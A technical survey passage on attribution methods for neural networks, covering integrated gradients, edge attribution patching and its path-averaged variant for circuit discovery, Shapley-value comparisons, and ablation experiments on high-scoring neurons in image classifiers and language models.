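Integrated gradients suits questions about amounts, such as how much each of several thousand neurons contributed to a sum that crossed a threshold. Nobody plans to ablate these neurons one by one, and the boundaries between them may be arbitrary, so it helps that the credits don't depend on how finely the analyst divides them. The *Local Additive Feature Attribution* survey treats a disagreement between methods as a difference in which axioms they keep, and recommends that researchers report the reference value and the path with the credits.

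An analyst who uses the Shapley value still has to choose a game, as Sundararajan and Najmi emphasize. A popular alternative to a fixed baseline fills in missing features with values typical of cases that share the known ones. In one of their examples, the model computes $y^2$ and ignores $x$, and the case being explained has $x=y=5$, a combination so rare that knowing either value identifies it. Each variable gets a credit of 11.25, although $x$ has no effect on the model. Similarly, when a linear model of diabetes progression used only three of its ten variables, the other seven also received credit. An ablation experiment that replaced missing activations with values inferred from the intact units would run the same risk. It could credit a unit that no later component uses, because that unit's activation predicts the activation of a unit that matters. Replacing each activation with a fixed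 baseline value avoids this problem.

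## Scoring the edges of a circuit with path integrals

A circuit specifies connections as well as units, so finding one automatically means scoring every connection. Exact patching is too slow for this except in small models. Researchers usually estimate the effects of patching from gradients, either at a single point or averaged along a path from a contrasting prompt to the original one. The path version resembles integrated gradients, but its scores are not Aumann–Shapley values and don't add up to the change in output.

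### What an edge carries

If $z_u$ is what component $u$ writes to the residual stream, then component $w$ reads

$$r_w=\sum_{u\text{ before }w}z_u.$$

The token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words of the prompt, count as the first component. The edge from $u$ to $w$ is one term of this sum, and patching it replaces only that term with its contrasting value $z'_u$.

An attention head reads the residual stream separately to compute its queries, keys and values, so each earlier component has three edges to it. In GPT-2 small, a head with $\ell$ layers below it comes after the embeddings and $13\ell$ other components (12 heads and one MLP block per layer), so it has $3(1+13\ell)$ incoming edges. The 144 heads together have 31,320 incoming edges, the 12 MLP blocks have 1,014 and the final output has 157, for a total of 32,491.

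Hanna and colleagues built a dataset of 1,000 sentences for the Mary-and-John task, and patching every edge on every sentence takes more than 32 million passes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that the compute needed to patch every component grows in proportion to the number of components. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Qwen2.5-0.5B, still a small model, has 179,749 edges.

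### One gradient for every edge

Attribution patching replaces these reruns with a linear estimate. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it for single activations and extended it to connections. Let $F$ be the output of interest, such as the model's margin for "Mary" over "John". Patching the edge from $u$ to $w$ changes $r_w$ by $z'_u-z_u$. If $F$ is nearly linear over a change of that size, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

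$$F(r_w+z'_u-z_u)\approx F(r_w)+(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\nabla_{r_w}F.$$

The gradient $\nabla_{r_w}F$ includes everything that happens after $w$ reads its input. Reversing the sign turns the estimated effect of the patch into a credit, which is positive when the edge supports the behaviour:

$$\mathrm{EAP}(u,w)=(z_u-z'_u)\cdot\nabla_{r_w}F.$$

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, named this edge attribution patching (EAP) and used it to score whole models. They explain that one backward pass is enough because all the edges into $w$ share one gradient. Since $r_w$ is a plain sum, a small change to any of its terms has the same effect as an equal change to $r_w$ itself. GPT-2 small has 157 sources and 445 places that read from the stream. Two forward passes, one per prompt, give the 157 differences, and the backward pass gives the 445 gradients.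 A matrix multiplication then produces every score.

Attribution patching saves a lot of computation even when scoring units rather than edges. Nanda considered patching each attention head of GPT-2 XL separately at each position of a 100-token prompt, which takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes, an estimated speed-up of 30,000 times.

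Linearity also makes the scores easy to combine. The scores of all the edges entering $w$ sum to the attribution score of $w$'s whole input, because the differences $z_u-z'_u$ sum to $r_w-r'_w$. Scores for heads in the same layer add up in the same way, but scores from successive layers do not, because a change in one layer also acts through the next layer.

The estimate fails when the output curves between the two settings. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the leading error as $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. One extra backward pass can compute this term. A more familiar problem is saturation on the original prompt, which can make an edge score too low. Nanda worries more about these false negatives than about false positives. Exact patching of the shortlisted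 edges can correct scores that are too high, but it misses edges that scored too low to be shortlisted. Kramár and colleagues identified two kinds of failure that cause false negatives.

### Averaging the gradient along the input path

Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP-IG, keeps the difference in the source's output and replaces the single gradient with an average. The complete procedure, from a pair of prompts to a circuit, has seven steps:

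1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and save every output $z'_u$. Do the same for the original prompt to get every $z_u$. The prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions match.
2. Let $E'$ and $E$ be the token embeddings of the contrasting and original prompts. For $k=1,\dots,K$, feed the model $E'+\frac kK(E-E')$ and run it forward and backward, recording the gradient at every $r_w$.
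3. Average the $K$ gradients at each $r_w$.
4. Score each edge by multiplying the difference in its source by the average gradient at its target:

$$\mathrm{EAPIG}(u,w)=(z_u-z'_u)\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_{r_w}F\Bigl(E'+\tfrac kK(E-E')\Bigr).$$

5. Repeat this for every prompt pair and average the scores.
6. Start a circuit that contains only the final output. Among the edges that end at a component already in the circuit, add the one with the largest absolute score, together with its source. Continue until the circuit has the chosen number of edges.
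7. Remove any component that has no incoming or no outgoing edge in the circuit, and repeat until none are left.

With $K=1$, the only point is the original prompt, and the method reduces to EAP.

Syed and colleagues select edges more simply, by keeping those with the largest absolute scores. This often leaves components that connect to nothing. Selecting edges backwards from the output guarantees that every selected component can affect the output, but some may still receive nothing from the prompt. Such a component receives only contrasting values and computes its contrasting output, so pruning it changes nothing. On a subject–verb agreement task, pruning removed EAP's 100- and 200-edge circuits entirely.

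If a strong edge's target reaches the output only through a weak edge, the greedy search must add the weak edge first, and it may stop before adding either. Hanna and colleagues say that finding the best connected subgraph exactly is probably intractable. They use absolute scores because components that work against the correct answer are also part of the mechanism. Keeping only edges with positive scores would improve the circuit's performance but misrepresent the model.

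### Why the KL divergence defeats EAP

The margin between two names suits the Mary-and-John task, but other tasks need a different measure. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which works for any of them, measures how far the patched model's next-word probabilities $q$ differ from the original model's probabilities $p$. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

The divergence is useless for EAP because it gives every edge a score of zero. Its gradient with respect to the patched model's logits is $q-p$. EAP takes this gradient on the original prompt before patching anything, so $q=p$ and the gradient is zero, both at the logits and at every earlier component. Syed and colleagues avoid the problem by using task-specific measures.

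EAP-IG takes most of its gradients on blended prompts, where $q$ differs from $p$. Only the last point, the original prompt, contributes nothing. The scores are therefore usable, but they don't estimate the divergence that a single patch would cause.

Suppose ten edges feed directly into the output and each supplies a tenth of the difference in a logit between the two prompts. For small differences, the divergence grows with the square of the change in the logit, so patching one edge produces about a hundredth of the total divergence. EAP-IG averages the gradient along a path where all ten edges change together, so with many steps it gives each edge about a tenth of the total. This is a sensible way to divide the total, but each score is about ten times the effect of patching that edge alone.

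### Other ways to average

The choice of path affects both the scores and the compute required. The alternative that takes the least compute averages the gradients at the original prompt and the contrasting prompt, without following a path between them. Hanna and colleagues tested this at Nanda's suggestion. EAP-IG with two steps instead uses the gradients at the halfway point and the original prompt.

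Marks and colleagues interpolate activations. Hanna and colleagues' version for edges moves a source's output from $z'_u$ to $z_u$ while keeping everything upstream at its original value, and averages the gradient at each target along the way. GPT-2 small has 25 groups of components that can move together (the embeddings, 12 sets of heads and 12 MLP blocks), and each group needs its own series of passes.

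The AutoCircuit software by Miller and colleagues mixes the outputs of all the components at once. According to Hanna and colleagues' reading of the code, each component passes on $tz_u+(1-t)z'_u$, where $z_u$ is what the component computes from its already mixed inputs, so the mixing compounds with depth. In a chain of linear components at $t=\tfrac12$, a signal that crosses three edges keeps an eighth of its difference from the contrasting run. It would keep half in EAP-IG, which mixes only the embeddings.

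The table gives the cost per prompt pair on GPT-2 small, with five steps wherever a method uses a path.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every edge | 32,493 | 0 |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| Average of the two prompts' gradients | 2 | 2 |
| EAP-IG | 6 | 5 |
| All components mixed at once | 6 | 5 |
| Activation interpolation in 25 groups | about 125 | about 125 |

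Interpolating strictly one component at a time takes even longer. Zhang and Wang count 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B with ten steps, which adds up to about 25 days on one GPU for a single task. Since 1,024 patched forward passes would measure the heads' effects exactly, the extra work makes sense only for splitting each head's effect among its outgoing edges.

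EAP-IG, by contrast, is fast. On GPT-2 small with 100 examples, Zhang and Wang measured 1.6 seconds for EAP and 4.9 seconds for EAP-IG. Testing the resulting circuits at ten sizes added 12 to 24 minutes. The same averaging works for nodes, which matters for fine-grained units because they have too many edges to list. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applies it to models with up to 350,208 MLP neurons, which form about 60 billion pairs.

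### The game behind each score

In the ablation game whose players are the edges, patching one edge $e$ in the original run measures $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{e\})$, the edge's marginal contribution when it is the last edge restored. EAP is a linear estimate of this quantity.

Nanda's main examples run in the other direction, inserting original activations into the contrasting run. That experiment belongs to a mirror-image game, in which the two prompts swap roles. It doesn't measure $v(\{e\})-v(\emptyset)$, the marginal contribution of the first edge restored, because an intact edge in the edge game carries whatever its source currently computes. If every other edge carries contrasting values, the source still computes $z'_u$, and restoring the edge changes nothing. Only the direct edge from the embeddings to the output can affect the output by itself. Averaging the gradients from the two prompts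 therefore combines estimates from two games.

A network with three edges shows how far the methods can diverge. The embedding $x$ is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. Component $u$ copies $x$, and the output is $\min(x+u,1)$. The signal can reach the output directly or through $u$, and either route alone is enough to make the output 1. The last two rows of the table give complete credits for the edge game.

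| Method | $x\to u$ | $u\to$ output | $x\to$ output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two prompts' gradients | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| EAP-IG | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Activation interpolation, one component at a time | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All components mixed, fixed differences | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.43 |
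| Integrated gradients over edge gates | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value of the edge game | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

In this example, EAP predicts the effect of each single patch exactly, because the other route always keeps the output at 1. EAP-IG gets these effects wrong, and taking more steps would not help. A single patch changes only the target and its descendants, but halfway along EAP-IG's path every component computes from blended embeddings, a state that no single patch creates. The average here includes the unsaturated half of the path, so EAP-IG gives credit to redundant routes that individual patches don't detect. This may be an advantage for finding a circuit, so agreement with exact patching is not the only sensible test of the method.

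EAP-IG is not an Aumann–Shapley value either. It multiplies every gradient by the source's total change, the same shortcut that makes IG-inputs incomplete for units. If $u$ squared its input instead of copying it, each edge into the output would score 0.62, for a total of 1.24, although the output rises by only 1. When $u$ copies its input, the edges into the output do sum to 1, but all three edges sum to 1.5 because EAP-IG credits the same signal both on its way into $u$ and on its way out.

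Activation interpolation computes an Aumann–Shapley value, but for a smaller game. If one component moves while everything upstream stays intact, the players are the edges leaving that component, and their scores sum to the exact effect of patching it. In the example, the edges leaving $x$ share its effect of 1, and the edge leaving $u$ gets the effect of patching $u$ alone, which is 0. The total over all edges equals the change in output here, but in general it is a sum of separate patching effects and need not equal that change. When parallel components move together, the edges leaving the group share the effect of patching the whole group.

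### What a complete edge credit requires

Completeness is possible in two senses, and both take about as many passes as EAP-IG. One treats the credit as a flow. As the embeddings move from contrasting to original, pair each gradient with the source's movement at that moment:

$$C(u,w)=\int_0^1\nabla_{r_w}F\cdot\frac{dz_u}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

This is conductance applied to edges. By the chain rule, the credit entering any intermediate component equals the credit leaving it. The credits of any set of edges that cuts every route from the embeddings to the output exactly once therefore sum to the full change in output. In the squaring example, the direct edge has credit 0.62 and each of the two edges on the route through $u$ has credit 0.38, so the credits of the edges into the output sum to 1. We can compute these credits with the same stepwise sum we used for units. Adding up the credits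 of all the edges in the network would count the same credit more than once, as it would for units in successive layers.

To divide the output change once among all the edges, the analyst has to interpolate the switches that turn edges on and off. Give every edge a gate, as Arora and colleagues do for units, so that it carries $tz_u+(1-t)z'_u$, and raise all the gates together from $t=0$ to $t=1$. If $z_u(t)$ is the output that $u$ computes from its gated inputs, the credit for an edge is

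$$A_e=\int_0^1\bigl(z_u(t)-z'_u\bigr)\cdot\nabla_{r_w}F(t)\,dt.$$

At each $t$, the integrand is the derivative of the output with respect to that edge's gate. The derivatives for all the edges add up to the rate at which the output changes, so the credits sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. These credits are the Aumann–Shapley values for divisible edges. Hanna and colleagues' formula for the AutoCircuit rule is very similar and uses the same states along the path, but it multiplies the average gradient by one fixed difference $z_u-z'_u$. Recomputing that difference at every step would make the scores complete.

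The result matches the edge game's Shapley value when the network is linear. The change in output is then a sum over routes from the embeddings to the output, with each route's contribution multiplied by the gates along it. No route uses an edge twice, so the function is multilinear in the gates. Each edge on a route with $k$ edges receives $1/k$ of the route's contribution, because $\int_0^1t^{k-1}\,dt=1/k$. Freezing the attention patterns, normalisation divisors and slopes of the MLP neurons would make the network linear, but the credits would then describe the frozen network.

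Curvature makes the Aumann–Shapley and Shapley values differ for edges, as it does for units. In the three-edge example, the gated output along the path is $\min(t+t^2,1)$, which saturates at $t\approx0.62$. The path integral assigns 0.62 to the direct edge and 0.19 to each of the other two, while the Shapley values are $\tfrac23$ for the direct edge and $\tfrac16$ for each of the others.

Choosing the edges of a circuit requires only a ranking, so an incomplete score may work as well as a complete one. But EAP-IG scores cannot support a claim that a hundred edges account for 60% of a behaviour, because they do not sum to a fixed total.

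## Ablation experiments on high-scoring neurons

If a score measures how much a neuron contributes to the output, removing a high-scoring neuron should change the output more than removing a low-scoring one. Many studies use this test, but they differ in how many neurons they remove at once, what values they substitute for the neurons' activations, and which output they measure. These choices can affect which scoring method looks best.

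### Removing one filter at a time

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception image classifier with 5,484 filters. For each of 100 photographs, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, ablated them one at a time and recorded how much the raw score for the predicted label fell. They repeated this with the top ten filters from each of three other methods: activation, gradient times activation, and internal influence, which averages the gradient along the path but ignores how much the filter's activation changes. They also ran the test on a small convolutional network that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the measured drops.

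| Score | Inception | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Activation alone gives almost no information about a filter's effect on the output. Internal influence is even worse in the sentiment network, where its scores tend to have the wrong sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to the network's word embeddings, whose values are mostly negative. Internal influence ignores these values, which conductance takes into account.

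Gradient times activation ranks first in both networks, but Dhamdhere and colleagues regard its lead as largely an artefact of the test. Ablating one filter leaves all the others at their actual activations. Gradient times activation uses the gradient at those same activations, so it misestimates the effect of ablation only if the output changes nonlinearly as that one filter's activation falls to zero. Conductance averages gradients over faded versions of the whole image, in which the other filters' activations have changed too.

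Conductance is also at a disadvantage because its baseline differs from the ablation's. Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated a filter by setting its bias to minus infinity, which forces its output to zero. Conductance starts from the filter's activation on the baseline input, such as a black image. If a filter has an activation of 5 on the photograph and 3 on the black image, the ablation removes all 5 units and gradient times activation uses all 5, but conductance covers a change of only 2.

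The correlations were also computed on different filters, because each used the ten that its own method ranked highest. Correlation ignores scale, so a method whose scores were all ten times too large could still have a correlation of 1. The experiment is good evidence against using raw activation, but weak evidence for preferring the gradient to conductance unless the aim is to predict the effects of single ablations, and running those ablations gives the exact answer.

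### Changing the prediction and recognising the class

Dhamdhere and colleagues also counted how many high-conductance filters they had to ablate before Inception changed its predicted label. The average was 3.7 and the maximum was 16, with only three of the 100 images needing more than ten. Ablating the top ten filters by internal influence changed the label for only five images. This test removes several filters together, so it favours the single gradient less. But they reported no count for gradient times activation, so it is unclear whether one gradient would have found equally influential filters.

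Their feature-selection experiment does include that comparison. They chose four groups of five image labels, such as five kinds of boat, and used about 30 training images per label to find the filters with the highest total scores. A linear classifier then had to tell the five labels in each group apart using only the activations of those filters. The table shows its average accuracy on new images, in per cent; guessing would score about 20.

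| Filters chosen by | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |

Conductance leads throughout, although its advantage over gradient times activation shrinks from 12 points with 5 filters to about 3 with 20. On one group of randomly chosen labels, 5 filters gave 88% accuracy with conductance and 68% with gradient times activation. Conductance leads less consistently on the boats, where internal influence was about a point ahead with 15 filters.

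A filter can carry information about a class that the original network hardly uses but a linear classifier can exploit, so this experiment does not measure contribution. The results do suggest that conductance picks filters whose importance is specific to a class, which is useful for choosing filters to inspect.

### Predicting the removal of a set

Shrikumar and colleagues corrected the baseline mismatch and removed many neurons at once. They used a handwritten-digit classifier with a black image as the baseline. In each of two convolutional layers, they found the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from those on the black image, and set them to their black-image values. They then compared the actual change in the output with the sum of the removed neurons' scores. The output was the top class's raw score minus the average over all classes. The same neurons were removed for every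 method, and the scale of each method's scores now affected the result.

| Score | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| Gradient × change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

Integrating the gradient gave almost the same result as using the plain gradient. Using ten times as many steps didn't help, so numerical error in the integral cannot explain the result. The simplest explanation is that the gradients barely changed between the black image and the digit, although larger changes could also have cancelled out in the totals. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this result, because the plain gradient fails when a network saturates.

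Completeness guarantees that the conductances predict the effect of returning the whole layer to its baseline, but not the effect of returning only a tenth of it. Even exact Shapley values can mispredict the effect of a partial ablation, since they are the same for AND and OR. Summed scores can be wrong whenever the removed neurons interact with the ones that remain.

DeepLIFT's large advantage in the second layer comes from the RevealCancel rule, which its default settings apply to the fully connected layers. With the Rescale rule alone, the advantage disappears. At each neuron, RevealCancel separates the positive from the negative contributions and averages the effect of adding each group before and after the other, which is a two-player Shapley value computed locally. This may capture some of the interactions that a gradient misses, though one small digit classifier is too little evidence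 for a general preference. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds and conductance with ten steps took 564, but Shrikumar and colleagues note that better batching would narrow the gap.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied integrated gradients to the neurons of BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words, to find where it stores facts. For the prompt "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, they moved neuron activations from zero to their actual values in 20 steps and integrated the gradient of the probability of "Dublin". They did this for all 36,864 neurons in the model's MLP layers, at the position of the blank.

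A neuron that scores highly on one prompt might respond to its grammar or vocabulary rather than to the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore scored several rewordings of every fact, about nine on average. For each wording they kept the neurons with at least a fifth of the top score, and they discarded any neuron that didn't recur in most of the wordings. They adjusted the required share of wordings for each type of fact until an average of two to five neurons per fact remained. They called the remaining neurons, about four per fact, the fact's "knowledge neurons".

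Over 34 types of fact, setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing the neurons chosen by the comparison method, which selected them by activation, had almost no effect. The probability fell by 1.5% when they were set to zero and by 1.3% when they were doubled. The doubling result provides information that the scores don't, because the integration path stops at the actual activation.

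The selected neurons were also fairly specific. Two facts of different types shared 0.09 neurons on average, compared with 1.92 when neurons were selected by activation. The open-source repository *knowledge neurons* reports broadly similar results from an independent replication, except that suppressing a fact's neurons affected unrelated facts slightly more. Its author suspects that some of these "unrelated" facts were actually rewordings of the same fact.

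As with Inception, raw activation is a weak baseline, because many neurons are active on almost every prompt, whatever fact the prompt concerns. These experiments don't include a comparison with gradient times activation, which would have shown whether the integral was worth its extra computation.

### Singly or together

The meaning of a knowledge-neuron score depends on whether the other neurons are held fixed while one is changed. The paper's formula holds them at their actual values, which makes the score equal to the effect of ablating that neuron alone. If the score is computed this way, the suppression experiment is partly circular, because it ablates the neurons whose individual ablation was already known to do the most damage.

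The running time suggests that Dai and colleagues scaled all the neurons of a layer together instead of interpolating each one separately. They report an average of 13.3 seconds to find the neurons for a fact with nine prompts. Interpolating 36,864 neurons separately, with 20 steps on each prompt, would take 6.6 million forward and backward passes, or about half a million per second. Scaling each layer's neurons together needs only 2,160 gradient evaluations. The replication's estimate of about a day on a good GPU for the whole dataset of 253,448 prompts also rules out separate interpolation.

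The published scores are almost certainly IG-activations computed on groups of neurons. If the program scaled one layer at a time, the scores within a layer add up to the probability lost when all of that layer's neurons are set to zero at the blank, and each score is the neuron's Aumann–Shapley share of that total. The suppression experiment is less circular under this reading, because a high score no longer guarantees that removing the neuron will matter.

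### What the neurons know

The experiments show that a few neurons can change the probability of a word. The name "knowledge neurons" also implies that these neurons store facts, which the experiments don't establish. A neuron could raise the probability of "Dublin" because it stores a fact about Ireland, because it responds to any request for a city, or because it promotes that word in many contexts.

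Dai and colleagues used texts from the web to test whether high-scoring neurons were linked to facts. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 in texts that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 in texts chosen only for mentioning the first, Ireland. But the blank replaced the answer in the first set and a random word in the second, so neurons that respond whenever the context calls for a place name would produce a similar difference.

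Neurons of this kind are also involved in grammar. The tutorial *Knowledge Neuron Suppression* sets a single BERT neuron to zero and measures the effect on the model's choice of determiner, a word such as "this" or "these". Choosing the right determiner requires no knowledge of the world. The scoring method searches for neurons that raise the probability of a target word, whether that word completes a fact or a noun phrase.

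The selection procedure is also partly circular, because keeping only the neurons that recur across wordings presupposes that a fact uses the same neurons however one asks for it. The procedure excludes any neurons that support the fact under just one or two wordings, which may be one reason why suppressing the selected neurons leaves most of the correct answer's probability intact.

Editing experiments test a stronger claim, because they try to change the model's answers. Dai and colleagues changed the selected neurons' output weights to update single facts or erase whole types of fact. According to the forum post *knowledge neurons in pretrained transformers*, erasing the 5 to 30 neurons associated with a relation such as "place of birth" removed 40–60% of the model's facts of that type. A small set of neurons can evidently be necessary for many answers, but it remains unclear whether they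 store the answers or help to retrieve them from elsewhere.

### A model that ranks search results

Later studies also removed randomly chosen neurons as a control, which the first BERT experiments had not done. In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) studied MonoBERT, a cross-encoder that reads a search query and a passage together and decides whether the passage is relevant. They computed conductance with 100 steps, starting from an input of only padding tokens. They scored neurons separately for the verdicts "relevant" and "non-relevant", then set the highest-scoring ones to zero.

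The table shows the resulting percentage fall in nDCG@10 on MS MARCO, the dataset used to train the model for its task. nDCG@10 measures ranking quality and is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results. Removing 0.01% of the neurons means removing about 20.

| Neurons set to zero | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for "non-relevant" | 2.4 | 42.9 | 52.1 |
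| Highest for "relevant" | 3.1 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| Highest on the average of both | −0.6 | 29.3 | 37.4 |
| Random, in the same layers | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Conductance clearly finds neurons that matter more than random ones from the same layers. Ablating the "non-relevant" neurons did similar damage on five datasets from other fields, where ranking quality fell by 36% and 48% at the two larger sizes.

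The result for the "relevant" neurons is harder to explain. They rank just as high for their own verdict, yet removing 1% of the network's neurons on that basis lowered nDCG by only 9%, which was not statistically significant. Other neurons may compensate for the removal. Another possible explanation is that nDCG depends only on the order of the passages, so it doesn't change if removing a neuron lowers every passage's score by the same amount, however much the neuron contributed to each score. As with Inception, the ablation also used zero, while the scores used a padding input.

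Vast and colleagues expected the neurons that scored highly on every dataset to form a core set for judging relevance. Removing these neurons had little effect, lowering performance by at most about 12%. This is weaker evidence against a core set than it seems, because fewer neurons score highly on every dataset than on any single one, so fewer were removed.

### The choice of target

The choice of which output a path integral explains matters a great deal in recent work on larger language models. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) object that the knowledge-neuron method uses only the probability of the correct answer among all the words in the vocabulary. A neuron that makes the model more likely to answer with one of the letters A to D raises the probability of the correct and wrong options together, so it gets a high score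 without helping the model choose between them.

Li and colleagues' method, NeuronLLM, keeps the integral but changes its target to the probability of the correct option relative to the other three. It also shuffles the options to reduce the effect of lucky guesses, and identifies "bad" neurons with strongly negative scores as well as "good" ones. They scored neurons on five examples from each of four tasks, ranging from finding names in a sentence to commonsense reasoning. To impair a model, they set good neurons to zero, doubled bad ones, or did both, changing 100 neurons in all. The table shows the average loss of accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy.

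| Neurons chosen by | LLaMA 2 7B | Baichuan 2 7B | LLaMA 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronLLM, good and bad | 51.4 | 54.2 | 33.0 |
| NeuronLLM, good only | 42.1 | 46.0 | 22.8 |
| IG, correct option minus average wrong one | 34.6 | 16.3 | 4.6 |
| IG, correct answer | 30.3 | 18.7 | 4.0 |
| Knowledge-neuron selection | 12.8 | 23.7 | 5.4 |
| Activation | accuracy rose | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Random | accuracy rose | accuracy rose | 0.4 |

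The methods in the first five rows all integrate gradients from zero, but they differ in their target and in how they combine scores across examples. For example, the knowledge-neuron method uses much the same score as the method in the row above it but picks the neurons that most often score highly, which gives worse results on one model and slightly better results on the other two. An experiment that compares one version of integrated gradients with activation can therefore show little about integrated gradients in general.

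NeuronLLM's lead may be partly overstated, because Li and colleagues tried mixtures of good and bad neurons in steps of 10% and reported the best result, which favours a method with two useful groups to mix. The results for good neurons alone are a fairer comparison, and NeuronLLM still does best there on all three models. Improving a model is also harder than breaking it, and doubling the good neurons while zeroing the bad ones raised accuracy by 17%, 23% and 9% on the three models.

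In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) used the model's preferred answer, right or wrong, as the target for scoring neurons. They reasoned that some high-scoring neurons drive confident answers through shortcuts that don't carry over to new tasks. Using ten examples per task, they scored the neurons and then searched for the layer to prune, and the share of its top-scoring neurons to remove, that most improved accuracy.

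On LLaMA 2 7B, this pruning raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 44.9% to 49.7%, and added 7.6 points on a set of yes-or-no questions. Random pruning generally brought no improvement. A neuron can therefore contribute strongly to a model's answers while making them less accurate, so a high score for its effect on the answers does not show that it improves accuracy. The search over layers also matters, because Ali and colleagues found that pruning top-scoring neurons in the wrong layer makes the model worse.

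Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution*, studied social stereotypes. They gave a model sentences about, for example, a "sensitive person", and integrated the gradient of a measure of its confidence in guessing the person's gender. They report that fixing the top-scoring activations just before the final layer at a constant reduced bias with little loss of general performance. The scores are calculated for a change from zero to the actual activation, so they directly estimate the effect of this edit only if the constant is zero.

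### When the whole task collapses

Removing more neurons produces larger effects, but these can be harder to interpret. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 4 to 20 billion parameters on law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and translation. Integrating gradients for every neuron would have taken too long, so they scored each neuron by gradient times activation. For each task, they set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero (5,529 neurons in Qwen3-8B).

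Removing the high-scoring neurons reduced most test scores almost to zero. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 80% to 0.8%, compared with 75% after removing the same number of random neurons. A single gradient is enough to find neurons that a model needs. The study did not include an integrated version of the score, so it cannot show whether a path integral would have found them more precisely.

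On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, the same model fell from 79% to 0%. A model that had lost only its common sense would guess and be right about half the time, so a score of zero suggests that the model stopped giving answers in a form that could be scored. In both Qwen3 models, removing the neurons for one task also ruined performance on nearly all the others. In three of the remaining models, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, the effects were much more confined to the chosen task.

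The random control changed scores more than Onami and colleagues suggest when they call it almost identical to the intact model. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on a Swiss law exam from 14% to 44% and lowered Gemma-3-12B's from 40% to 7%. Ablating the neurons ranked most important raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on PIQA from 11% to 23%. These changes probably reflect the format of the answers more than legal or physical knowledge. Comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers would separate format from knowledge better than counting correct responses.

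### Path integrals and sampled Shapley values

All these experiments test a score by the effect of one particular removal. Testing whether a path integral approximates the Shapley value of the ablation game would require computing both for the same hidden units.

In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) define a neuron's Shapley value using the other neurons in its layer as the remaining players. Because computing the exact value takes too many runs, they replace it with integrated gradients from a zero baseline, on the grounds that integrated gradients is the Aumann–Shapley value. But the Aumann–Shapley value can differ from the Shapley value, and the main experiments don't check the approximation against sampled Shapley values.

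Khakzar and colleagues studied which neurons belong to the "critical pathway" for an image. Pruning methods look for a small set of neurons that preserves the output, but that set can consist of neurons that had nothing to do with the original computation. The researchers showed this on the image classifier VGG-16 with a greedy pruning method designed to expose the flaw. The method kept 10% of the neurons, and about 69% of those had been inactive on the original image and became active only because of the pruning. Integrated gradients never selects such neurons, because a unit whose activation equals its baseline gets no credit.

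Khakzar and colleagues prove that, within a single layer, the Shapley value also gives no credit to an inactive neuron. When the game covers several layers, however, it gives some credit to inactive backup units.

Dixit and colleagues estimated Shapley values by sampling instead of computing path integrals. In a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons, they removed the 40 neurons with the highest values. Accuracy fell to chance level when training had included a penalty on large weights, and to 50% when it had not. Removing the other 160 did not harm the penalised networks. Training can evidently make a network depend on a few neurons, and a removal test then gives clearer results than it would on a network where many neurons can substitute for one another.

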